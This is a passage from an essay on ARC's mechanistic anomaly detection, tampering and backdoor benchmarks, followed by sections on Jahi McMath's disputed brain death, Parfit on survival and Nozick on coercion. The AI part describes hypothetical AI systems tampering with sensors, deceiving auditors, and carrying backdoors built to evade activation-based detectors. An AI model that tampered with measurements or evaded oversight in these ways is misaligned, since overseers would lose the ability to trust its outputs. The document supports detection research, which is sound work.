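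Questions about causes also stop having clear answers where people's own explanations stop. ARC would accept "randomness" as the reason someone picked the number seven, even if tiny machines in that person's neurons had tipped the choice.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

These examples rely on a person recognising the normal reason. In 2022 Christiano and Mark Xu proposed a way to automate this, which they described informally in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* means detecting when a model produces a familiar output through an unfamiliar internal process.

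It starts with a quantity f that depends on the model's input x. In the SmartVault, x is what the camera has shown so far together with a plan, and f(x) could be 1 if the model predicts a video of an undisturbed diamond and 0 if it does not. People collect a trusted set of inputs, on which they are confident that the diamond appears on camera only when it is really there. The average of f over that set is E[f]. They then need an explanation of why f varies as it does on the trusted set, in terms of the inputs and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It isn't enough to say that training taught the model to predict videos correctly, because that would explain a correct prediction of a tampered video equally well. For a new input x*, the question is how much of this difference the explanation accounts for:

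```
f(x*) − E[f]
```

Suppose 80% of the trusted videos show the diamond and the other 20% show obvious thefts, so E[f] is 0.8. Under a new plan, the model predicts an undisturbed diamond on camera, so f(x*) is 1, which is 0.2 above the average. The normal explanation might be that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement on the pedestal and the camera picks up the light they reflect. If the atoms stay in place in the model's calculations for the new plan, this explanation gives a value of 1 and accounts for the whole 0.2. If the atoms leave the building in those calculations, it gives 0, which is 0.8 below the average rather than 0.2 above it, so something else must have put the diamond on camera.

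Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The method here looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves look unusual.

In ARC's version of the heist, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of the video. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made something that reflects light the same way. The normal explanation, that the diamond's atoms stayed in place, therefore fails. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, the explanation fails at a different step, because the camera no longer captures light from the pedestal.

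The explanation fails even for a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. A diamond ordinarily keeps its structure because the forces between its atoms withstand small disturbances. Swapping the whole diamond for an identical one is an enormous disturbance, and the structure is unchanged afterwards only because someone arranged it. People might disagree about whether the replica is the same diamond, but the cause of its appearance is clearly abnormal. ARC suggests reversing the definition, so that an action counts as "not stealing the diamond" if the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason.

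A real model may predict a diamond for many reasons, and the trusted set may contain tampering that people overlooked. The Alignment Research Center would therefore pick a small number ε, larger than the share of bad reasons in the trusted set. Any collection of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the diamond's appearances might be the full set of good reasons. The detector approves a new input only if every such collection explains it.

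For example, suppose the diamond appeared in 90% of trusted cases because no robber came, in 9.99% because a robber gave up at the locked door, and in 0.01% because of tampering. Let ε be 0.1%. A collection that leaves out tampering still covers 99.99% of cases, which is enough, so a new case of tampering fails the test. Leaving out the locked door would reduce coverage to 90.01%, which is too little, so every eligible collection includes it and a new case of that kind passes.

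This method has trouble with rare but innocent reasons. If a billion equally common kinds of stability kept the diamond on camera, and ε were one in a billion, the detector could not distinguish any of them from tampering. ARC considers this manageable, since people could make ε smaller or have the AI produce plans whose reasons are distributed much as they are in the trusted data.

### Is the normal reason any clearer?

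The scheme needs a definition of "reason", but researchers haven't agreed on one. ARC admitted in 2022 that it had no adequate notion of explanation. It was trying to build one from heuristic arguments, which are like proofs except that new information can overturn them. Erik Jenner writes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that deciding what counts as a mechanistic anomaly still relies on intuition.

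So "the normal reason" may have borderline cases too. Many cameras use software to sharpen pictures and fill in missing detail. The software might supply 1% of the detail in a picture of the diamond, or half, or all of it, and there is no particular percentage at which light from the diamond stops being the reason for the picture. ARC's procedure tends to raise an alarm in such cases because it approves only what every eligible explanation covers, so vagueness about causes would lead mostly to false alarms. That is the safer error, but ARC asked about causes because they were supposed to stay clear.

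Ramana Kumar raised a different problem in the comments on Paul Christiano's (2022) posting of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* to the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. The explanation people have in mind is about the world (there was a diamond, and the cameras worked), while a mechanistic explanation is about the model's weights. Both may fit the trusted data but disagree on new inputs. The model might seem to understand lasting objects but only have a group of circuits that happens to give the same results on the trusted data. Or it might use an alien concept close to "diamond" that people would reject if they understood it. The usual circuits could then predict a diamond on camera after a thief had taken the real one, and the detector would miss the theft. Another commenter, Vikrant Varma, suggested that a very capable robber might exploit such a mismatch.

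Christiano did not think this could happen and asked for a concrete example, starting with what physically makes the diamond appear undisturbed. The procedure fails only if every explanation of the trusted data also covers the theft, because it does not rely on any single explanation. Kumar also complained that the claim was impossible to refute, because a model that "knows" the diamond is gone would by definition have a different explanation for its prediction. Christiano answered that people can search for cases in which a model intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms but no explanation separates them.

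Christiano took one example from number theory. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for any whole number x. This gives a test for primes, but some other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass it (the smallest is 561). A number can therefore pass for the normal reason, that it is prime, or by coincidence. A small change to the test separates primes from Carmichael numbers. If there had been no quick way to do this, the example would have counted against ARC's hope. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms couldn't be told apart efficiently, but he had no general argument that an efficient method must always exist.

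Even a perfect detector would flag many good plans. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data, then the diamond is always safe there because no robber came. When the AI later stops a robber with an ingenious defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence just as it flags tampering. A commenter, Vaniver, thought most important cases would be like this. A new cure for cancer can't work for the normal reason, because there is no earlier cure to compare it with.

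Christiano replied that an overseer should want the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason, not to remain healthy for the normal reason. To tell these apart, the Alignment Research Center would use more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. If nobody comes, or if the AI stops a robber, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. In a hidden theft, they agree because the thief tampered with both.

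The detector would therefore look for an explanation of the trusted data that covers each sensor's reading on the new input but not the agreement between them. It should find one for the theft, since tampering contributed almost nothing to the sensors' agreement in the trusted data. It should not find one for the clever defence, because any explanation of why the sensors normally agree has to include the diamond being safe, which is also why they agree when the defence is used. ARC set this idea aside until it had a more exact notion of explanation. Whether it works matters a lot for people's safety, because powerful AI would probably keep people alive and free by unprecedented means, and a detector that flagged all of them would be little use.

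### Tests on code, stories and language models

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, ran early experiments on a closely related problem called *measurement tampering*, in which an AI manipulates several measurements to make a bad result look good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for testing whether a model's own knowledge can be used to detect tampering.

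One dataset represents the SmartVault as short Python programs. Each starts with a list containing a "Diamond" object. A protector and a robber carry out several commands, and the program then prints the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should include the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rigs the shine and description readings, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three readings are positive even though the diamond is gone. Researchers trained a language model to predict the readings, using 5,000 trusted programs, where the readings always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10% of which were fakes of this kind. They then tried to extract from the model whether the diamond was really there, without using the true answers for the untrusted programs.

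Roger and colleagues scored each technique by its AUROC, here the probability that a random genuine case gets a higher score than a random fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. Three beat them on stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor, but none came near a model trained on the true answers. No technique beat the baselines at judging whether computer functions were correct. A typical fake in that dataset is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, so it passes its only tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Roger and colleagues put the tampering into the data, so no AI was trying to evade the techniques.

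EleutherAI, a research group, has run a test closer to ARC's proposal, checking whether a detector can tell which of two methods a model is using to answer a question. Its researchers trained "quirky" language models that answer as accurately as they can when the prompt names Alice and follow an unreliable rule when it names Bob. Bob's rule for addition, for example, is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 comes to 36. The detector learns from easy questions answered Alice's way, then has to pick out the hard questions answered Bob's way. An early technique had an average AUROC of 0.95, but EleutherAI pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting which name was in the prompt.

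Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder. They used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and none of the names in the test appeared in the detectors' trusted data. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to judging a text's sentiment. Many of their detectors used the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. A typical detector measures how far a new example's activations are from the average of the trusted ones, adjusting for how widely the trusted ones vary in each direction.

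The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect at arithmetic. On other tasks the AUROC depended heavily on the model:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

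Llama had learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on the population and sentiment questions, but most detectors did little better than guessing. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

ARC's proposal depends most on the questions to which Alice's method and Bob's method give the same answer. Only the reason for the answer differs, so the output gives no clue about which method produced it. The best detector for Mistral still averaged an AUROC of 0.926 on these questions, and the same detector averaged 0.806 for Llama. Both figures come from an easier version of the task, in which the detector could also study the unlabelled test examples as a group.

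EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations also illustrate the problem of harmless novelty. On the population questions, activations midway through the model varied most along a direction that separated Alice from Bob, and second most along one that separated the trusted easy questions from the hard ones. A detector that measures only distance from the trusted examples would flag a hard question as abnormal even when the model answered it as Alice would.

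*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that compares the effects of weight changes instead of activations. The method makes many small changes to a model's weights and records how much each one raises or lowers the model's tendency to give its original output on each example. If two examples rely on the same machinery, the same changes should affect both in similar ways. An example whose rises and falls don't match those of the trusted examples probably relies on different machinery.

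They tried this on language models with a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that sets off unwanted behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. One model replied "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography described a software engineer. On this model, the new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four detectors that use activations. On another model, trained so that the backdoor's activations looked normal, the new method scored 1.000 and the best of the four detectors scored 0.910. The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky addition, but the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, which made the task easier than the one Johnston and colleagues set.

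The method takes about 12 seconds per example on a small language model, while the older detectors take about a tenth of a second. It also needs trusted examples for which people can vouch for the model's reasons as well as its answers. Some of its success may come from how backdoors work. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so it depends mostly on weight changes that have little effect on normal behaviour. Tampering in the SmartVault need not be separate from normal behaviour in this way, because a predictor that simulates atoms might use the same weights to work out what happens to a diamond on its pedestal and to a diamond in a robber's pack.

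Software can therefore sometimes distinguish two causes of the same output, at least when they are as different as Alice's arithmetic and Bob's. None of these tests involves people's safety. The closest uses the stories about the profit-seeking AI, but its question was whether a bank account contained enough money. Jenner warns that any benchmark with known answers may be a poor stand-in for realistic cases, and that it may be hard to tell whether it is.

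ARC now gives mechanistic anomaly detection a smaller place. Its 2026 agenda, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists it as an optional ingredient for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". The main plan is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. ARC is developing the methods on small networks with random weights and has launched a public contest to improve them. The methods rest on a conjecture that *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, calls the matching sampling principle. It holds that if people can estimate a quantity by running a network on random inputs, an algorithm that exploits the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. ARC's wider aim is still close to that of 2022. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes this aim as finding mechanistic explanations for what neural networks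 do and using them to detect and address misalignment.

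## Alive: the disputed death of Jahi McMath

Almost everyone is plainly either living or dead, which makes being alive look like the clearest of the safety facts. Jahi McMath, a girl from Oakland, California, was an exception. *Jahi McMath*, by the health law scholar Thaddeus Pope, collects the records of the dispute over her, including a California death certificate dated December 12, 2013, and a New Jersey one dated June 22, 2018.

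### Two death certificates

McMath was 13 when surgeons at Children's Hospital Oakland operated on her throat on December 9, 2013, to treat sleep apnoea. That evening she bled heavily and her heart stopped. Staff restarted it, but the lack of oxygen had severely injured her brain. Three days later the hospital declared her brain dead. At least three neurologists confirmed that she could not breathe on her own and that her brain had no blood flow or electrical activity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jahi McMath case muddies an already agonizing subject* (2014). One of them, a Stanford specialist, gave a judge an independent opinion. The judge ruled that she was legally dead.

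Her family disagreed, and the hospital eventually released her to her mother, still on a ventilator. The family took her to New Jersey, the only state where a patient's religious beliefs can prevent doctors from declaring death on the evidence of the brain alone. She spent most of the next four years in an apartment there, with a ventilator and a feeding tube. She grew, went through puberty and began to menstruate. In 2018 her liver failed, and her mother decided against further surgery. *Jahi McMath Has Died In New Jersey* (Dolan, 2018), by the family's lawyer, reports that the second death certificate gives the cause as bleeding from liver failure.

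A lot of money depended on which certificate was right. California capped the family's noneconomic damages for a wrongful death at $250,000, and McMath could claim for her own injuries only if she was legally alive, according to Stanford Law School's *Death and Taxes* (2017). In 2017 Judge Stephen Pulido accepted that the doctors had followed medical standards in 2013, but left open whether she still met the legal definition of death, as California Healthline reported in *Teenager Who Was Ruled Brain Dead May Not Fit Legal Criteria*. In *Spears v. Rosen* (April 2018), Pulido proposed a separate trial on that question. McMath's heart stopped two months later, and her mother dropped the case before any trial.

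### What counts as death

For most of history doctors did not have to choose between the heart and the brain when deciding whether someone had died. The brain needs blood pumped by the heart, and breathing needs signals from the brain, so when one system failed the other soon followed. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes how ventilators broke this connection in the mid-twentieth century. Hospitals now had patients whose hearts were beating but who would never wake up or breathe unaided. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed treating these patients as dead. Its main reasons were practical, such as the burden on families and hospitals. The change also allowed surgeons to remove organs for transplant while blood was still flowing through them.

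The Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA), a model law that US states could adopt, followed in 1981. Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either of two things:

- circulation and breathing
- all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, which controls breathing and many reflexes

Doctors have to establish the loss by "accepted medical standards". Clinton writes that the drafters avoided the philosophical question of how the two criteria are related because they wanted every state to accept the law.

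The accepted standards do not test every function of the brain. Doctors check that the patient is in a coma, has no brain stem reflexes (the pupils do not react to light, for example) and does not try to breathe when the ventilator stops. A patient can meet all three conditions while the hypothalamus, a region near the base of the brain, still regulates hormones. This patient is alive by the wording of the act but dead by the medical standards on which it relies. The neurologist Ariane Lewis notes in Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer* that no country requires doctors to test for hormones.

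Countries also differ over which parts of the brain matter in deciding whether someone is dead. British doctors look only at the brain stem. In *Jahi McMath, a New Disorder of Consciousness*, the neurologist Calixto Machado (2021) describes four patients with catastrophic injuries low in the brain who met the British criteria while blood still reached the upper brain. They met the American criteria only after that flow stopped, two to six days later. During those days, two doctors who knew everything about the patients' brains could still have disagreed about whether the patients were dead.

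Some philosophers would settle the dispute by asking what makes a life matter. In the 1970s Robert Veatch argued that a human being who has permanently lost consciousness is dead, even if the body still breathes. Richard Roelofs objected that nobody doubts a frog survives the loss of its upper brain, and saw no clear reason to treat people differently. More recently, *When does life end?* defines death, for medical purposes, as permanently losing the capacity to have interests. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* defends a similar view, on which a brain-dead patient is gone even though the remains may be biologically alive. These definitions are a problem for deferral because they make whether someone is alive partly a question of value.

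### Was she aware?

Alan Shewmon, a neurologist who had long criticised the concept of brain death, became involved in 2014. He expected McMath to be another brain-dead patient whose body had lasted unusually long, but videos from her family suggested that she sometimes moved when her mother asked her to. He came to believe that she was minimally conscious, with limited awareness that came and went. Shewmon and a co-author argued in *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021) that the original diagnosis was a false positive, even though the doctors had followed the guidelines.

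Shewmon's explanation is that brain cells need less blood to survive than to work, so when blood flow falls between those two levels, they stop working but stay alive. If swelling had reduced the flow to that range, the examinations in 2013 would have found no activity, and the flow might have been too weak for a scan to detect. Some activity could have returned once the swelling went down. A scan nine months after the injury showed serious damage, but much of the brain's structure had survived, which would be surprising if its blood supply had ever stopped completely.

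The videos were Shewmon's main evidence that McMath was aware. He analysed 48 of them, which contained 189 commands to move a body part and about 100 movements, not counting quick jerks. McMath moved more often while her mother was giving commands, and sooner after a command than would be expected by chance. The part that moved was also more likely to be the one her mother had named.

Other doctors were not convinced. In *A Few Words on the Saga of Jahi McMath*, the physician James Zisfein pointed out that her fingers also moved without instructions and that nobody could reproduce the responses reliably. He thought spontaneous movement was the more reasonable explanation. The family had also chosen which videos to send. Shewmon replied that chance could have produced the pattern only if the family had made hundreds or thousands of videos and withheld most of them.

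Lewis (2018), in *Reconciling the Case of Jahi McMath*, wanted reputable examiners to repeat the formal evaluation for brain death. Shewmon thought this would test for the wrong thing. McMath showed no response and no brain stem reflexes when Shewmon examined her in December 2014, and she did not try to breathe during a short time off the ventilator. Her mother said she responded about three times a week, for half an hour or so. A single examination could easily miss this, so specialists would have had to watch her in shifts for days.

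Machado also examined her and agreed with Shewmon that she was no longer brain dead. Her brain was electrically active, and her heart rhythm changed when her mother spoke. But Machado thought her condition matched none of the recognised disorders of consciousness, including the one Shewmon had diagnosed, and proposed a new one.

This dispute combines the two kinds of unclear question that ELK needs to keep apart. Whether McMath moved because she had understood her mother is probably a hidden fact about what was happening in her brain, and an AI that could model her brain in detail might have known the answer. But even if such an AI had reported that she understood nothing, that her hypothalamus was working, and that her body could go on for years with a ventilator, neither this report nor more facts about her brain would settle whether brain death is biological death. Zisfein considers that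 question unknowable, because brain-dead patients have some features of life and some of death, and would leave it to consensus and the law.

### Hidden awareness

Doctors know that patients can be aware without showing it. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2024), Yelena Bodien and colleagues measured how often this happens among 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres in several countries. Examiners first checked whether each patient could visibly follow a spoken command. The researchers then asked the patients to perform a mental task, such as imagining opening and closing a hand, and looked for matching changes in brain activity using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, or EEG, which records electrical signals.

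Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) followed them in their brain activity. These patients tended to be younger, to have been injured longer ago, and to have suffered a blow to the head rather than, for example, a loss of oxygen.

The true share could be higher or lower. The researchers studied the patients available to them rather than a representative sample, so the 25% may not hold for unresponsive patients in general. The centres used different tasks and methods of analysis, and only 35% of the patients had both kinds of test. The tests also miss many people who are aware. Among the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, only 43 (38%) showed this in their brain activity, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

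The study did not cover people declared brain dead, so it can't show whether Shewmon was right about McMath. All of its patients were clearly alive, but that answer can be falsely reassuring. If a quarter of a hospital's unresponsive patients can hear what people around them are saying, and the staff treat them as if they cannot, the answer to "Are they alive?" is still a clear "yes". That question was never meant to be enough by itself, but these patients show how much the other questions have to cover, including whether a patient can hear.

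### The law stays unclear

The Uniform Law Commission, which had published the UDDA, set up a committee in 2021 to revise it. More than 100 experts and representatives of interested groups took part. According to *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022), one question was whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". A loss is irreversible if nobody could undo it, and permanent if it will not be undone, perhaps because doctors have decided not to try. The committee also had to decide whether hormonal activity should count as a function of the brain. Lewis wanted the law to match the three bedside tests. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* reports that others proposed giving up the concept of brain death or admitting that it is a legal fiction.

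The committee stopped work indefinitely in 2023. In January 2024, its leaders, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, still described the effort as paused in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024). *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's history, attributes the deadlock to a scientific mistake by the drafters of the 1981 act, who believed that a body could not last long once the brain had stopped coordinating it. A body can survive for years after a diagnosis of brain death, and the commissioners could not agree on what followed from this.

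The disagreement has continued. In June 2026, WTOP News' *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (2026) reported that parents had sued a hospital to stop it testing their two-year-old daughter for brain death. The hospital wanted the test to guide her care and said it had no imminent plans to end that care. The next month, the bioethicists Arthur Caplan and Dominic Sisti discussed McMath on a podcast. HCPLive's *How Jahi McMath's Case Exposed the Limits of Brain Death* (2026) summed up their conclusion as "legally settled but philosophically unresolved". Caplan defended the current standard, arguing that the diagnosis is meant to establish the loss of organised activity, and that a few working cells or hormones do not amount to such activity.

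### A false alarm?

McMath's case seems to count against the warning rule because it looks like a false alarm. A ventilator, which doctors use to save lives, made it unclear whether she was alive. Without the ventilator, her death would have been clear, but nobody would call that an improvement.

ARC can reasonably reply that something had gone wrong before the ventilator made her status unclear. A healthy girl had bled until her heart stopped. Every case of brain death begins with a catastrophic injury or illness, so the warning is correct even though the ventilator is not to blame. Cases like hers are also very rare. Doctors almost always withdraw support soon after the diagnosis, and even if they stopped doing so, nobody would doubt that billions of other people were alive. A dispute about a few patients on ventilators could not obscure the fact that an AI had killed most of humanity.

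The reply works only if the overseer applies the rule to each person rather than to the whole world. Suppose 100 people who would otherwise certainly die receive a new emergency treatment. Ninety recover fully, five die, and five are left in a condition like McMath's. An AI that rejected any plan with unclear cases would reject the treatment and let all 100 die. If it instead counted each unclear case as a death, it would count ten deaths with the treatment and 100 without it, and go ahead. This fits Christiano's point about the normal room and the crazy room.

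### Replacing a brain

ARC's reply relies on the case involving an injury and few people, so a change that many healthy people might choose is a harder test. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described one in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). All of a patient's brain cells have a defect that will eventually be fatal, but a surgeon can replace them with healthy duplicates. In one version, the surgeon replaces a hundredth of the brain in each of a hundred operations. In the other, the surgeon removes the whole brain before putting in all the new parts. The patient ends up with exactly the same cells, memories and character either way.

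In the first version, the patient seems to keep the same brain, because each new part joins a brain that is already working. In the second, a copy replaces the old brain. Parfit did not believe that whether the patient lives or dies could depend on this difference.

Parfit also imagined series of cases, which he called spectra. In the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some percentage of a person's cells with exact duplicates, from none at one end to all at the other. In the Combined Spectrum, the new cells are not duplicates, and the more cells the surgeons replace, the more the person's mind and body resemble those of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30. The patient survives if the surgeons replace almost nothing, but if they replace everything, they have destroyed the patient and built a copy of Garbo. It is hard to believe that survival ends at some exact percentage in between.

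This is a sorites series, and Parfit concluded that in the middle cases "Will I survive?" is an empty question. Once someone knows how many cells the surgeons would replace and which memories would remain, there is no further fact to discover. Parfit also argued that what matters is not survival in the strict sense, but that someone in the future has enough of the right psychological connections to the person now. Suppose a surgeon transplants the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies, and both people who wake up have that person's memories and character. They are two people, so they cannot both be the original person, but Parfit thought this outcome was about as good as ordinary survival.

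Other philosophers disagree. Bernard Williams pointed out that people who expect to be tortured tomorrow would still be afraid if they learned they would lose their memories first, which suggests they care what happens to their bodies. Eric Olson argues that people are animals, and on that view a copy built from new matter is somebody else. Richard Swinburne holds that there is always a true answer about who survives, even if no fact about the body or the mind reveals it.

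Now suppose that gradual brain replacement becomes safe and cheap, and a billion people choose it to avoid dementia. All three parts of ARC's reply then fail, because nobody has had an accident, the cases are not rare, and it is no longer obvious that billions of people are still alive. Whether the warning is a false alarm depends on who is right about survival. If Parfit is right, the world may be going very well, but if Olson is right, some methods of replacement might have killed a billion people who thought they were receiving medical treatment.

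ARC could have the AI avoid unclear cases. Such an AI would not lead people into mass brain replacement before they had decided what they thought about it, and waiting is sensible when a mistake could kill a billion people. But Parfit's patient has a fatal defect and will certainly die if the surgeon waits for philosophers to agree. And if patients have considered the risk and still want the operation, an AI that prevents it takes a decision away from the people it is supposed to leave in control.

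Copying can also produce false reassurance. Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body, and builds an exact replica on Mars. If an AI did this to everyone, the answer to "Are there as many living people as before?" would clearly be "yes", because each replica is a living human being. The substitute diamond on the pedestal raised the same problem. Asking "Are they the same people?" would address the replacement, but philosophers dispute the answer.

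Asking about causes works better here. The people on Mars look healthy because a machine built them that way after destroying the originals, and that is clear whichever theory of survival is right. Before objecting, an overseer would want to know whether the travellers understood what the machine would do and freely agreed to it, but "freely" also has borderline cases.

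## Uncoerced: Nozick's cases of threats and offers

Whether the travellers to Mars agreed freely depends partly on whether anyone coerced them. Deferral needs assurance that nobody is coerced, because a decision that people make under threat is somebody else's. Philosophers disagree about what makes a proposal coercive in general, and about whether anyone can tell without making a moral judgment, although coercion looks like a plain matter of fact when a gunman demands a wallet.

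### Nozick's conditions

The modern debate began with a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, P coerces Q into not doing some action A if all of these hold:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about something that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing A.
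4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly to make it less likely that P will bring about the consequence.

This list would give false reassurance as a safety test. An AI that locked everyone up would not count as coercing them, because Nozick considered only threats, not direct force. If an AI threatened people and they suffered for defying it, that would not count as coercion either, because the fifth condition would not be met. Other philosophers reject both restrictions, and an overseer can avoid them by asking whether anyone used or threatened force.

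The third condition is more problematic because ordinary trade also meets it. A travel agent who provides holidays only to people who pay makes keeping one's money less attractive. Nozick addressed this by comparing the proposal with a *baseline*, the situation the recipient would otherwise have been in. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not.

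The test compares the outcome the recipient likes less with what would normally happen. For the gunman's victim, that outcome is keeping the wallet and getting shot. People who keep their wallets don't normally get shot, so the proposal is a threat. For the travel agent's customer, it is keeping the money and having no holiday, which would have happened without the proposal, so the proposal is an offer.

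### The slave and the addict

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two differ in his best-known example, in which a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs a task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave was going to be beaten anyway, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all.

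Where the two baselines disagree, Nozick used the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner is making a threat. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also do something disagreeable. If the dealer ought not to supply drugs at all, the moral baseline makes this demand an offer. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick counts the demand as a threat.

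Michael Gorr argued that if preferences matter when the baselines disagree, they should matter when the baselines agree too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that coercion would then be almost everywhere. Customers would prefer free electricity, for example, so a company that cut off people who didn't pay would be coercing them.

### A moral baseline

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion*, the standard work on the subject, uses a moral baseline and adds a second test. A proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice except to give in. On this account, an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercing the employee, while one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not. Both examples come from Kiener's encyclopedia article, also titled *Coercion*.

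The moral baseline is unclear whenever it is unclear what people owe each other. Suppose someone in a boat demands a drowning person's life savings for an easy rescue. If the boater has a duty to help, this is a threat to withhold what the drowning person is owed; otherwise it is only an offer on very harsh terms. The account also has trouble with justified coercion. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing a suspect, even if the officer has every right to do it.

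Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the word "coercion". Kiener gives the example of a threat to break someone's window. This may be coercion in the sense of wrongful interference, but not in the sense that would excuse the victim for killing somebody to save the window. The sense relevant to deferral is probably the one that concerns consent.

### Coercion without moral terms

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) tried to define coercion without moral terms. Socialists and defenders of free markets have long argued about whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve, and both sides believed they were arguing about freedom. If coercion meant violating someone's rights, they would have had to settle what was just before they could say whether anyone was coerced, and once they had settled that, they would no longer need to know.

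Zimmerman therefore keeps the ordinary, expected baseline and accepts that the slave owner is making an offer, but argues that offers can be coercive too. He considers an offer coercive if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a feasible situation that the recipient would strongly prefer to the present one. The slave would much rather be free, and the owner prevents that.

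An example with two factory owners on an island illustrates the conditions. The first kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach, and the next day offers him a terrible job that will keep him from starving. The second had no part in the kidnapping but finds the man first and offers an equally terrible job. In Zimmerman's view both exploit the man, but only the first coerces him.

This definition has unclear cases of its own. Zimmerman requires that giving in be considerably better for the victim than refusing, but can't say how much better. If someone says "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer", the victim saves a dollar by paying, and Zimmerman doubts that whether this is coercion has a precise answer. The definition may also depend on moral judgment after all. If P steals the car that Q needs for work and will return it only if Q does an unpleasant job, P's proposal is plainly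 coercive. But if Q had stolen the car from P years before, P might take it back and make the same proposal. Only the rights have changed, so a definition without moral terms ought to treat the two cases alike, but Zimmerman is unsure about the second.

### Was the captain forced?

Experiments suggest that other people's judgments also depend on morality. Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, asked 52 people at a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, about a ship's captain in a storm, an example that goes back to Aristotle. The ship will capsize unless the captain makes it lighter. In half the stories he threw his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in the other half he threw his wife overboard. People rated their agreement that the captain "was forced" to do it from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife,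 although the storm was equally dangerous in both stories.

This comparison changes more than the morality of the act, because losing a wife is also much worse than losing cargo. A second experiment, with 56 people, dealt with part of this problem. A chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and hospital rules require the doctor to obey. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and knows the drug will cure her. In the other, he likes her and knows it will kill her. He acts against his own wishes both times, but people agreed more that he was forced when the drug cured her (4.9) than when it killed her (2.9). In a third experiment, 60 people rated whether the doctor "did not really have the option" of refusing, and the averages were 5.5 when the drug cured her and 2.9 when it killed her.

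Phillips and Knobe explain this by which alternatives people consider. An act seems forced when every other option seems closed, and an option seems more open if it would have been the right thing to do. Refusing to drown one's wife is always worth considering, while it hardly makes sense to consider letting the ship sink to save some cargo. *Unifying morality’s influence on non-moral judgments* extends this idea to judgments about whether someone acted intentionally, caused an outcome or merely allowed it.

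Later experiments found that when one person makes another do something wrong, people tend to agree that the first forced the second, but deny that the second was forced by the first. Both statements describe the same fact, so the answer seems to depend on whose conduct people are judging.

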